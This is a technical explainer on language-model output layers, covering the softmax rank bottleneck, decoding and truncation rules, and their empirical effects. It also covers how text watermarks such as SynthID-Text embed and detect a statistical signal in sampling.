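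The limit on which distributions the model can express probably matters little for likely tokens and more for the many unlikely ones, whose probabilities the model cannot set independently. Errors in these probabilities are one reason to remove unlikely tokens before drawing the next word.

### Does the bottleneck slow down training?

Godey and Artzi think that the larger cost falls on training. The loss changes with each logit at the rate p_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. In the weather example, with h = (2, 1) and "grey" as the right answer, these rates are −0.428, 0.347, 0.077 and 0.004. If training could adjust each logit freely, it would move each one against its rate. The layers below, however, receive only

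Wᵀ(p − y)

which is about (−0.047, −0.255) here, so the update mainly raises the second coordinate of h.

The part of p − y that Wᵀ maps to zero never reaches those layers. In the weather example, this part is 83 percent as long as the whole vector. Godey and Artzi measured 95 to 99 percent on web text for models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so when the lost part is 99 percent as long as the whole vector, the surviving part is 14 percent as long.

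They also prove that the problem doesn't disappear with more data. To first order, one step of gradient descent changes the logit matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2d, with d from the change in W and d from the change in the hidden states. The ideal change has a rank close to V if nearly every token is the only continuation of some text in the data, as "earth" might be after "down to". A mixture of softmaxes doesn't help, because its gradient also passes through the d numbers of a hidden state.

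Losing this much of the gradient may do less harm than the percentages suggest. The lost part consists of changes to the logits that no change in h could produce, and the layers below still receive the exact gradient of the loss, Wᵀ(p − y). A model that could adjust every logit of every training text separately would be a lookup table and would learn nothing about new texts. A random W with a hundred tokens per dimension would also lose about 99 percent, so the figure follows largely from the shape of the matrix. A more informative measurement is that fewer than 1,000 directions could capture 70 percent of the gradient in Pythia 1B, so W could pass on much more of it if its directions matched the main ones.

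Godey and Artzi tested the consequences by training eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same six-layer transformer with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They replaced W with a product of two smaller matrices, which limited its rank to D, and doubled D from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. The model with D = 4,096 matched the final loss of the model with D = 32 after only 700 million tokens, which makes it 16 times as fast.

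| Rank D | Average benchmark score after 11 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 32 | 42.03 |
| 256 | 49.07 |
| 1,024 | 50.37 |
| 2,048 | 50.51 |
| 4,096 | 50.77 |

Most of the gain comes at ranks far below those of real models of this size. Raising the rank from 32 to 256 adds 7 points, while raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 adds only 0.4. The factor of 16 is therefore a poor guide to how much current models lose.

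The design also has two confounds. A higher rank means more parameters, and the totals range from 1.8 to 2.0 billion. Godey and Artzi reply that the gaps are much larger than this difference would predict, which seems right at the low end. The more serious confound is that a lower D also shrinks the set of distributions the model can express, so the experiment can't separate the effect of worse gradients from the effect of lower expressiveness.

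To separate them, Godey and Artzi invented a trivial language called SpamLang, in which every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. A transformer with at least two dimensions can express it almost perfectly. They trained a 576-dimensional model on 41 million tokens of it, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The sample they show for 16,384 symbols repeats its first symbol correctly, but with 131,072 the model soon drifted into other symbols and did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried.

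Scarce data might explain this failure, which isn't due to limited expressiveness. The training set contains about 640,000 sequences of 64 tokens each, which is 625 sequences per symbol for the smallest vocabulary and about 5 for the largest. Godey and Artzi note that every symbol still occurs about 300 times, but those occurrences are all in the same few sequences. A model that has to learn a separate vector for each symbol may have had too little training on each.

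### A second path for the gradient

Their follow-up offers better evidence. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a "copy head" next to the ordinary output layer. It compares the current hidden state with those at earlier positions, much as attention does, and gives each earlier token a probability of being copied. The final distribution is

p = (1 − λ) p_LM + λ p_copy

where p_LM comes from the ordinary output layer, p_copy from the copy head, and λ is a weight that the model computes for each position. The copy head's scores cover only the positions in the text so far, which are usually far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary. Its gradient therefore loses less on the way back. In a model with 135 million parameters, the copy head kept up to 85 percent of the gradient's length at early positions, while the ordinary output layer lost more than 99 percent.

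With the copy head, a model with 576 dimensions solved SpamLang for every vocabulary from 8,000 to 512,000 symbols. An ordinary model reached only 34 percent accuracy with the largest vocabulary. Scarce training data could still explain the ordinary model's low accuracy, because a model that points at an earlier position can copy a symbol that never appeared in training.

Two controls test the gradient explanation more directly. When the researchers blocked the copy head's gradient from reaching the layers below, most of the benefit disappeared. The copy head brought no improvement in models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the hidden dimension. The gradient explanation predicts both results, but neither is conclusive. The layers below may need that gradient just to learn what to copy, and copying a byte saves much less work than copying a word.

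In ordinary pretraining, the gains were much smaller than 16-fold. Models of 1.7 billion parameters with full attention reached the final loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.25 times as fast, and models whose attention covered only a window of 256 tokens did so twice as fast. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. About 60 percent of the tokens in the training corpus had already occurred in the preceding few thousand tokens, so the model could often copy, but predictions also improved for tokens that it didn't copy.

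*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) gives similar evidence from a different change to the output layer. It replaces each token with a signature of several code numbers, which the model predicts one after another. By their derivation, this raises the rank limit to several times d. Their model with about 1 billion parameters beat an ordinary one, with extra layers to equalise the parameter count, on 8 of 10 tasks. They attribute this mainly to the higher rank. But they trained each model only once, and the signatures also make tokens share parameters, which could help by itself.

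These experiments make it likely that the usual output layer slows training somewhat. The copy-head experiments stop at 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the slowdown in models with many billions is unknown. Simple repairs have failed so far. For instance, Godey and Artzi tried pushing the columns of W towards right angles and penalising the mismatch between the ideal and the actual change in the logits, but both slowed learning.

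### Low rank across whole continuations

The rank limit concerns one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar pattern over longer stretches of text. They built an extended logit matrix, in which each row corresponds to a history (a piece of text such as a prompt) and each column to a future (a possible continuation) paired with a token. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

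If one row is a weighted sum of others, the model's response to that history is the same weighted sum of its responses to the other histories, whatever text comes next. The output layer doesn't require such relations. It limits the columns for a single future to a rank of at most d, but a different future leads to different hidden states, and its columns can raise the rank by up to d. A few futures would be enough to make thousands of rows independent.

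Golowich and colleagues drew up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from text collections, mainly Wikipedia, and computed the matrix for a range of open models. A full matrix would have been too large to store, so they kept 50 tokens per future, usually the most likely ones. They then computed its singular values, which measure how much each successive independent direction contributes. The i-th singular value followed a power law:

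σ_i ≈ C × i^(−α)

For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, α was about 0.536, and for most models it was slightly above 0.5. The squared singular values of an ever-growing matrix have a finite sum only if α is above 0.5. In that case, some fixed rank approximates the matrix well however many histories and futures are added; otherwise, the necessary rank grows with the matrix. The exponent hardly changed between smaller and larger parts of the matrix, so Golowich and colleagues expect the law to hold for much larger matrices.

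"Low rank" is a generous description when the exponent is so close to the threshold. If the law held exactly with α = 0.536 for an infinite matrix, about 9,000 directions would capture half of the sum of squares, but capturing 90 percent would take some 40 trillion. With a slightly lower exponent, no fixed rank would be enough. The second measurement is more persuasive. Golowich and colleagues turned low-rank approximations back into next-token distributions and compared them with the model's own. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, again following a power law that stayed consistent for larger matrices.

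The relations between histories also helped with prediction. Golowich and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia passages and expressed each passage's row as a weighted sum of the rows of other passages. They then generated 15 tokens. At each step, they applied the same weights to the logits that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo gave after the other passages. The resulting distributions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. When they fitted the weights to next-token logits alone, the method did well on the first token but much worse on later ones. The longer futures must therefore carry information that the single-token matrix lacks.

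Golowich and colleagues also prove that if the extended logit matrix had rank r for every split of a text into history and future, a much simpler model could reproduce the language model's distributions exactly. The simpler model would hold r numbers, multiply them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and apply a softmax layer to the result. Real language models meet the rank condition only approximately.

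The pattern comes from training. Before its first training step, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo had an α of about 0.374, well below the threshold. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pretraining and then rose slowly towards its final value. Golowich and colleagues leave the reason for this as an open question.

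## How is one word picked from the distribution?

Decoding is the step that picks a token using the model's probabilities. Developers can change the decoding method without changing the model's weights, and this can turn good text into nonsense or the reverse.

### A plain draw

The most direct method is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generate a random number in that range. In the weather example with h = (2, 1), "grey" covers 0 to 0.572, "overcast" covers 0.572 to 0.919, "windy" covers 0.919 to 0.996, and "sugary" covers 0.996 to 1. If the random number is 0.83, the next word is "overcast".

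Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares picking a word to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces. The dart hits each piece with a probability equal to its length, so the order of the pieces doesn't matter. The throw carries no information about language, because the model has already set the lengths.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities therefore produces each text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. None of the other methods below has this property, so plain sampling is the natural choice for studying the model's distribution itself.

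### Always taking the top token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it uses no random number. It doesn't necessarily produce the most probable text. Suppose the most probable token after "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and the most probable token after "overcast" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "grey", which leads to a two-token sequence with a probability of 0.572 × 0.4, or about 0.23. Starting with "overcast" would have given 0.347 × 0.9, or about 0.31.

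Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once. With a beam width of k, the program extends each of the k partial texts by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the k most probable results. A width of 2 would find the better sequence here, though beam search isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text either. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that beam search works well for translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and less well for dialogue and stories.

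In open-ended writing, both methods tend to produce repetitive text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues documented this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) by having GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages. Roughly three quarters of the greedy continuations ended in a loop of one repeated phrase, as did more than a quarter of the beam-search continuations, but fewer than one in a hundred human-written texts did. Each repetition made the phrase more probable, so loops tended to continue.

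They also found that human writing mixes more and less probable words, so its probability per token rises and falls, while that of beam-search text stays high throughout. Text sampled at random also varies somewhat in this way. Even if the top token had a probability of 90 percent at every step, plain sampling would pick it 100 times in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts.

### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

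p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperatures of 0.5 and 2 have the same effect on the weather probabilities as doubling and halving the hidden state did earlier. As T approaches zero, the draw approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability. The table also lists the words that two truncation rules, explained below, would keep.

| T | grey | overcast | windy | sugary | Top-p 0.9 keeps | Min-p 0.1 keeps |
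|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.00003 | grey, overcast | grey, overcast |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.347 | 0.077 | 0.004 | grey, overcast | grey, overcast, windy |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.349 | 0.165 | 0.037 | grey, overcast, windy | grey, overcast, windy |

Temperature never removes a token. At T = 2, the absurd "sugary" has a probability of nearly 4 percent.

The danger is much greater with a real vocabulary. Suppose one token fits the context, and 200,000 others have logits 17 below it. Together, those 200,000 tokens have a probability of 0.8 percent at T = 1 and 30 percent at T = 1.3, even though each one is still extremely unlikely.

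### Cutting off the tail

Truncation sets the probabilities of some tokens to zero, divides the others by their sum so that they add up to one again, and then draws a token as usual. Truncation rules differ in which tokens they keep.

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, but the number of sensible next words varies widely. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is", where nearly all of the top 40 candidates would be implausible, with "The story begins with", where a limit of 40 might leave out many good ones.

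Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, comes from the same 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, it keeps "grey" and "overcast", whose probabilities add up to 0.919. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.622 and 0.378. The set grows when the distribution is flat and shrinks when one token has most of the probability.

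Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction m of the top token's probability. With m = 0.1 and T = 1, the cut-off is 0.057, so "windy" stays. In terms of logits, the rule is

z_i ≥ z_max − T ln(1/m)

For m = 0.1, it keeps all tokens whose logits are within 2.3T of the highest, where T is the temperature. This range widens as T rises, so it includes "windy" once T reaches about 0.87 and "sugary" once T reaches about 2.17.

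Locally typical sampling prefers tokens whose surprisal, −log p, is close to the entropy, which is the average surprisal. In the simple form that Aboulalaâ gives, it keeps tokens whose surprisal differs from the entropy by no more than a set amount δ. A common implementation instead adds tokens in order of closeness until they reach a set total probability. For the weather distribution at T = 1, the entropy is 0.91, the surprisal of "overcast" is 1.06, and that of "grey" is 0.56. A strict setting such as δ = 0.2 would therefore keep "overcast" and discard "grey", the most probable word. This is intentional, because the aim is to imitate the uneven predictability of human writing.

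Which words are kept can depend on whether the program applies the temperature before or after it truncates the distribution. With top-p 0.9 and a temperature of 2, a program that applies the temperature first keeps three words, and "windy" ends up with a probability of 17 percent. If the program truncates first, it keeps only "grey" and "overcast", and the temperature then changes their probabilities to 56 and 44 percent. Two programs with identical settings can therefore produce different text. The popular inference program llama.cpp truncates first by default.

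### Rules that keep the same tokens at every temperature

When a rule like top-p comes after temperature, raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the plausible tokens, which users may want, but also lets in implausible ones, which they rarely want. Several newer rules aim to separate these effects.

Top-nσ works on the logits and keeps every token that satisfies

z_i ≥ z_max − nσ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits. Dividing the logits by T also divides σ by T, so the kept set stays the same. In the weather example σ is about 1.95, and n = 1 gives a cut-off of 1.05. "Windy", with a logit of 1, just misses it.

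Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Min-k Sampling* that σ depends mostly on the huge number of irrelevant tokens. In the weather example, if the logit of "sugary" fell from −2 to −6, σ would rise to 3.6 and the cut-off would fall to −0.6. "Windy" would then become a candidate only because an already irrelevant word had become less likely.

Their own rule, Min-k, looks for a steep drop among the top tokens. It sorts the logits from highest to lowest as l_1, l_2 and so on, and computes for each position

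w_i = (l_i − l_{i+1}) / (i R)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest logit. The program cuts after the position with the largest w_i. Dividing by i favours drops near the top. The three drops in the weather example are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and R is 5, so the values of w are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The third is the largest, and Min-k keeps the first three words. Since some distributions have no clear drop, a fallback keeps at least τ/R tokens, with τ = 3 by default.

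Dividing by R can't change which position has the largest w_i, because R is the same for every position. Ding and colleagues nevertheless report that leaving out the division made the model collapse at high temperatures, presumably through some other part of the procedure, such as the fallback. Their proof that temperature has no effect covers only the search for the drop. Dividing the logits by T beforehand would change the size of the fallback, so the complete rule is independent of temperature only because their program truncates before dividing by T.

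Any truncation rule, including top-p, keeps the same tokens at every temperature if truncation comes before temperature scaling. Top-nσ has the advantage of keeping the same tokens in either order.

Another method, p-less sampling, has no setting to tune. It keeps the tokens whose probability is at least Σ p_j², which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would give the same token. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) counts it among the rules that temperature doesn't affect. This seems to hold only when truncation comes before temperature. In the weather example, if the program applies temperature first, p-less keeps only "grey" at T = 1 but both "grey" and "overcast" at T = 3.

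### Why truncation helps

The training loss penalizes a model far more for giving almost no probability to a token that then occurs than for spreading a little probability over wrong tokens. If the model gave the token a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. Moving 3 percent of the probability from the right tokens to wrong ones adds only about 0.03 per token. Training therefore pushes a model to leave a little probability on almost every token. This is sensible for prediction, but it is risky when the model writes text, because a wrong token may be picked.

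Small chances of error add up over a long text. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens have a total probability of 3 percent at each step. In a text of 500 tokens, a plain draw would pick about 15 of them, and the chance of picking none is less than one in a million. Even at 0.1 percent per step, the chance of picking at least one is 39 percent. One such token can do lasting damage because the model continues from the text that contains it. But real writing also contains improbable words, so a truncation rule always discards some good ones.

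*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) shows how a probability threshold can guarantee that the program draws only tokens that could really come next. Suppose the model gives each of these possible tokens at least 95 percent of its true probability. Together they then have at least 95 percent of the total, which leaves at most 5 percent for all the impossible tokens. Any token with more than 5 percent must therefore be possible. However, a 5 percent threshold also excludes many good words.

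They trace part of the error to the output layer's rank limit. If training has reduced the loss on a text as far as any change in h can reduce it, the gradient that reaches h is zero:

Wᵀ(p − q) = 0

The model's distribution p and the true distribution q must give the same weighted average of the token vectors, but they can differ in any way that leaves this average unchanged.

This makes it possible to identify some safe tokens without a threshold. In the weather example, the average is about (0.95, 0.75). A distribution that gives zero probability to either "grey" or "overcast" can't have this average, so both words must be possible continuations. But one distribution with this average gives "windy" zero probability, and another gives "sugary" zero probability, so either word's probability could come entirely from the shape of W.

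Because the test depends on the token vectors, it can accept a token and reject a more probable one, which no threshold can do. Finlayson and colleagues used the test to build a sampling method that beat threshold rules on open-ended text with fairly predictable next words. But the argument assumes that h is optimal for every text, which can't be quite true of a real model. Testing a token also requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

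### Do the truncation rules improve results?

The case for min-p comes mainly from *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), in which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced it. They reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than top-p, and higher accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. As La Rosa points out, the accuracy gains came from one model, Mistral-7B, at temperatures of 1.5 to 3.

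Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch disputed these claims in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). When they tried the same number of settings for every method, min-p's benchmark scores were indistinguishable from the rest. They also found that the original human evaluation had left out some of the data, and that min-p showed no advantage once they included it. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human evaluation, but Schaeffer and colleagues read its results as showing no improvement either. The objection about equal tuning is serious because a method tried with more settings will tend to have a better best score.

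La Rosa's September 2026 study does much to explain the disagreement. It covers thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The models answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options per question. They answered each question three times at every setting that involved a random draw. Ten of the models ran with a full set of truncation rules, each rule at its usual setting (top-p 0.95, top-k 40, min-p 0.05 and top-nσ 1.0).

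With plain sampling, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48 to 10 percent, while Qwen3-4B stayed at about 64 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct MMLU-Pro answers for these two models, averaged over versions with different numerical precision. The program truncated before applying the temperature in the last two rows, and after applying it in the other rows with truncation.

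| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 1.0 | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 1.3 | Qwen3-4B, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Top-p | 51.3 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 62.8 |
| Top-k | 51.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 | 61.2 |
| Min-p | 51.2 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 62.9 |
| Top-nσ | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Top-p, truncating first | 50.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 61.7 |
| Min-p, truncating first | 51.2 | 50.2 | 43.5 | 61.5 |

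The choice of method matters a lot for Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3, where changing only the order of operations raises its score with top-p by more than 20 points. The choice makes little difference for Qwen3-4B.

Scores fell because more answers hit the length limit or had no readable result. The share of such answers rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models, while the share of complete but wrong answers didn't rise. One of Llama's answers began with a sensible accounting calculation and ended in a string of unrelated words. This fits the idea that rare bad draws add up. In Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3, 51 percent of GSM8K answers ran to the length limit. A typical MMLU-Pro answer is nearly twice as long, so a constant risk per token would imply about 74 percent there. The actual figure was 86 percent, which is roughly consistent given that the two tests also differ in difficulty.

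Truncation helped where plain sampling had reduced accuracy. It improved accuracy for all four fragile models tested with it at a temperature of 1.3. In the six robust models that La Rosa tested at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest of 96 differences from plain sampling was a gain of 3.3 points. At a temperature of 1.0, only Llama-3.1-8B clearly benefited, and the recommended temperature in its configuration file is 0.6. Robust models also collapse at high enough temperatures. At 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each lost about 40 points on MMLU-Pro under plain sampling. Top-nσ prevented a collapse in every test up to a temperature of 2.0.

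The gains that the min-p and top-nσ papers reported are probably real, but they occur at temperatures that few people use. Results for Min-k follow the same pattern. On mathematics problems at T = 10, Ding and colleagues found that top-k, top-p and min-p scored almost nothing, while Min-k and top-nσ still worked. At T = 1, top-k, top-p and min-p were within a point of one another on GSM8K.

La Rosa's figures are too noisy to rule out modest gains at ordinary temperatures. For robust models, the statistical upper limit on the largest gain was 9 points, and Hermes-3-8B scored 36 percent on MMLU-Pro at T = 1 in one run and 43 percent in another. All 50 MMLU-Pro questions were about business, although a more varied set gave similar results for three models. The models also answered without a separate reasoning phase. When La Rosa turned reasoning on for Qwen3-8B, which had looked robust, its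 score on just 25 MMLU-Pro questions fell from 56 percent at T = 0.7 to 46 percent at T = 1.3. The tail may do the most harm in reasoning traces, because they can be very long.

The study also doesn't test whether top-p produces varied text without loops, which is what Holtzman and colleagues designed it to do. Their warning about greedy decoding doesn't apply to short problems with one correct answer. Greedy decoding was about as accurate as sampling at T = 0.7 for most of La Rosa's models, and 6 points more accurate for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro.

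It is unclear what makes a model fragile. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same pretrained model, but Hermes lost only half as much on MMLU-Pro, so post-training must matter. Perhaps it changes how far the unlikely tokens lie below the likely ones, but La Rosa didn't measure this.

### Commercial interfaces withdraw the settings

Default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1. La Rosa found a default of 0.8 in llama.cpp and, in July 2026, 1.0 in the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. Mistral recommends 0.15 for some of its models. Aboulalaâ writes that top-p is the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but gives no source.

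Developers can no longer change the temperature, top-p or top-k settings on recent Claude models. The first restriction came in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting a temperature and a top-p value together, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Anthropic applied the same restriction to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, a request that sets any of the three to a non-default value returns an error, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

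According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the rule applied to Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Sonnet 5 in June. In August, the company removed the three settings from its Python library, and in October it warned that code using them could fail with the new Claude Haiku 5.5. In November, it warned that text from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack Anthropic's watermark when a request changes these settings, so that model apparently still accepts them.

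The migration guide recommends using prompts to guide the model's behaviour instead. It adds that setting the temperature to 0, as many developers had done to get repeatable answers, never guaranteed identical outputs. The servers still have to pick each token somehow, but outside researchers can't repeat an experiment like La Rosa's on these models.

Some developers may not notice the change, because OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. A program that sets the temperature to 0.2 through OpenRouter will run normally, but the setting will have no effect.

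## What can change in the draw while the distribution stays the same?

The next-token distribution fixes how often each token should come up, but not where the randomness comes from. In the weather example with h = (2, 1), the random number 0.83 led to "overcast". That number could come from dice, electronic noise or a program. As long as every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, "grey" still comes up 57.2 percent of the time.

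Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. In slides on text watermarks, Raschka (2026) shows that with the same model and text, seed 42 always leads to "overcast" and seed 99 to "grey". Developers can therefore choose the source of randomness to serve another purpose, such as watermarking the text.

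### The Gumbel-max trick

Another way to draw from the softmax gives each token its own random number. For every token i, the program picks U_i at random between 0 and 1 and computes

G_i = −log(−log U_i)

This is called Gumbel noise. The program adds it to the token's logit and takes the token with the largest sum z_i + G_i. Here is one such draw for the weather example:

| Token | Logit | U | Gumbel noise | Sum |
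|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 3 | 0.3 | −0.19 | 2.81 |
| overcast | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 3.17 |
| windy | 1 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| sugary | −2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.63 |

"Overcast" wins this time. Over many draws, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. To see why, define a waiting time for each token:

t_i = −log U_i / exp(z_i)

Taking −log t_i gives z_i + G_i, so the token with the largest sum is the one with the shortest waiting time. These times follow the same law as the wait for the next click from a radioactive source that clicks exp(z_i) times per second on average. The chance that no source has clicked by time t is exp(−St), where S is the sum of all the rates. The chance that the first click comes from token i in a short interval dt is then exp(z_i) dt × exp(−St). Adding this up over all times gives

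exp(z_i) / S = p_i

In the weather example, the rates are about 20.1, 12.2, 2.7 and 0.14 clicks per second, or 35.1 in total. "Grey" accounts for 20.1 of that total, so it comes first 57.2 percent of the time.

The trick also works with temperature and truncation. The program divides the logits by the temperature T before it adds the noise, and excludes the truncated tokens from the comparison.

### Replacing the random numbers with a key

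A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector with a secret key can find. In 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one based on Gumbel noise. *Theory and AI Alignment* describes the scheme as replacing some of the randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermarking paper from Meta, describes the function, which takes the key, the last few tokens and a candidate token, and returns a number R between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random. The program uses them in place of the U_i and otherwise follows the Gumbel-max rule.

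The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes R for each token and adds up −log(1 − R). Each token contributes 1 on average in unmarked text. The total is higher in marked text because tokens with a high R were more likely to be chosen. If the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, the average contribution would be 1.5. A hundred such tokens would score about 150, while unmarked text of that length scores about 100 with a standard deviation of 10. But if only one token is possible, it is chosen whatever its R is, and the average stays at 1.

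The watermark preserves the model's distribution only when averaged over all possible keys. With one fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same answer. If the last few tokens have already appeared in the answer, the R values repeat too, which can trap the model in a loop. A program can avoid this by drawing normally in those cases. Sander and colleagues also switch at random between two keys, which restores some variety between answers but makes the watermark slightly harder to detect.

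### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, keeps some true randomness in the draw. Its developers published the method in *Nature* in October 2024 and released the code. The key and the preceding tokens, usually four of them, give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. They do this separately for each of several layers. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes how the program then picks the next token in a knockout tournament:

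1. With m layers, the program draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution. The same token can appear many times.
2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-layer score advances, and chance decides ties.
3. It pairs the winners, compares their second-layer scores, and continues in this way through all the layers.
4. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

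*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) puts the usual number of layers at 20 to 30. A tournament with 30 layers would need about a billion candidates for each token, so in practice programs calculate the result instead of drawing them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give the formula for one layer:

p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − q)

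Here g(x) is the token's score, and q is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. If "overcast" and "windy" score 1 while "grey" and "sugary" score 0, then q is 0.424. The probability of "overcast" rises from 0.347 to 0.547, and that of "grey" falls from 0.572 to 0.329.

This large change cancels out on average because the opposite assignment of scores is equally likely. It replaces g with 1 − g and q with 1 − q, which raises "grey" to 0.815. The two multipliers for any token add up to 2, so its average probability over the two assignments is exactly p(x). Scores in different layers are independent, so this also holds after 30 layers.

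With more than two candidates per match, the average no longer equals p(x). Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent. With three candidates per match, the rarer token wins 48.8 percent of the time when only it scores 1, 0.8 percent when only the other token does, and 20 percent when their scores are equal. The average over all four score combinations is 22.4 percent, so the scheme favours rare tokens. With two candidates, the average is exactly 20 percent. Larger matches produce a stronger signal but change the distribution.

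Another well-known family of watermarks distorts the distribution more directly, and averaging over keys doesn't undo the distortion. Before each token, the program uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then adds a fixed amount to every green logit. Adding 1 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by 2.7, even where the red token is the only correct one.

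A program detects SynthID-Text by recomputing the scores of the tokens in a text, which average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text. Each layer uses up some of the remaining uncertainty about the next token, so later layers add less evidence. Google's *SynthID* documentation describes a detector that classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. Sander and colleagues object that this detector, which learns from examples, can't guarantee a rate of false accusations, and they prefer a statistical test with a known error rate.

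### Does the watermark affect quality?

Google DeepMind's main test compared user ratings of marked and unmarked answers from Gemini. It covered nearly 20 million answers and found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

The Gemini test is large, but Google ran it and reported only totals. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, add that the test used only the version that preserves the distribution, so one would expect no difference. They tested that version themselves on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer with the same seed, and an unmarked answer with a different seed, and another model judged the quality. They also generated ten solutions per condition for each of 364 programming problems.

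| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Same, from changing only the seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's win rate for marked prose | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Correct programs, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

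The watermark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. The loss of about 3 points on Llama's programs was statistically significant, but it doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the average over keys. One set of keys could lead to worse code on some of these problems.

The detection rates assume a threshold that falsely flags 1 percent of unmarked texts. For code, detection was barely better than chance, and 25 to 31 percent of the samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

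### Claude's watermark and the EU rule

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. On August 14, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the method with the weather sentence. The key and the preceding words determine whether the next word is "grey" or "overcast", but they don't make a word like "nubilous" a candidate.

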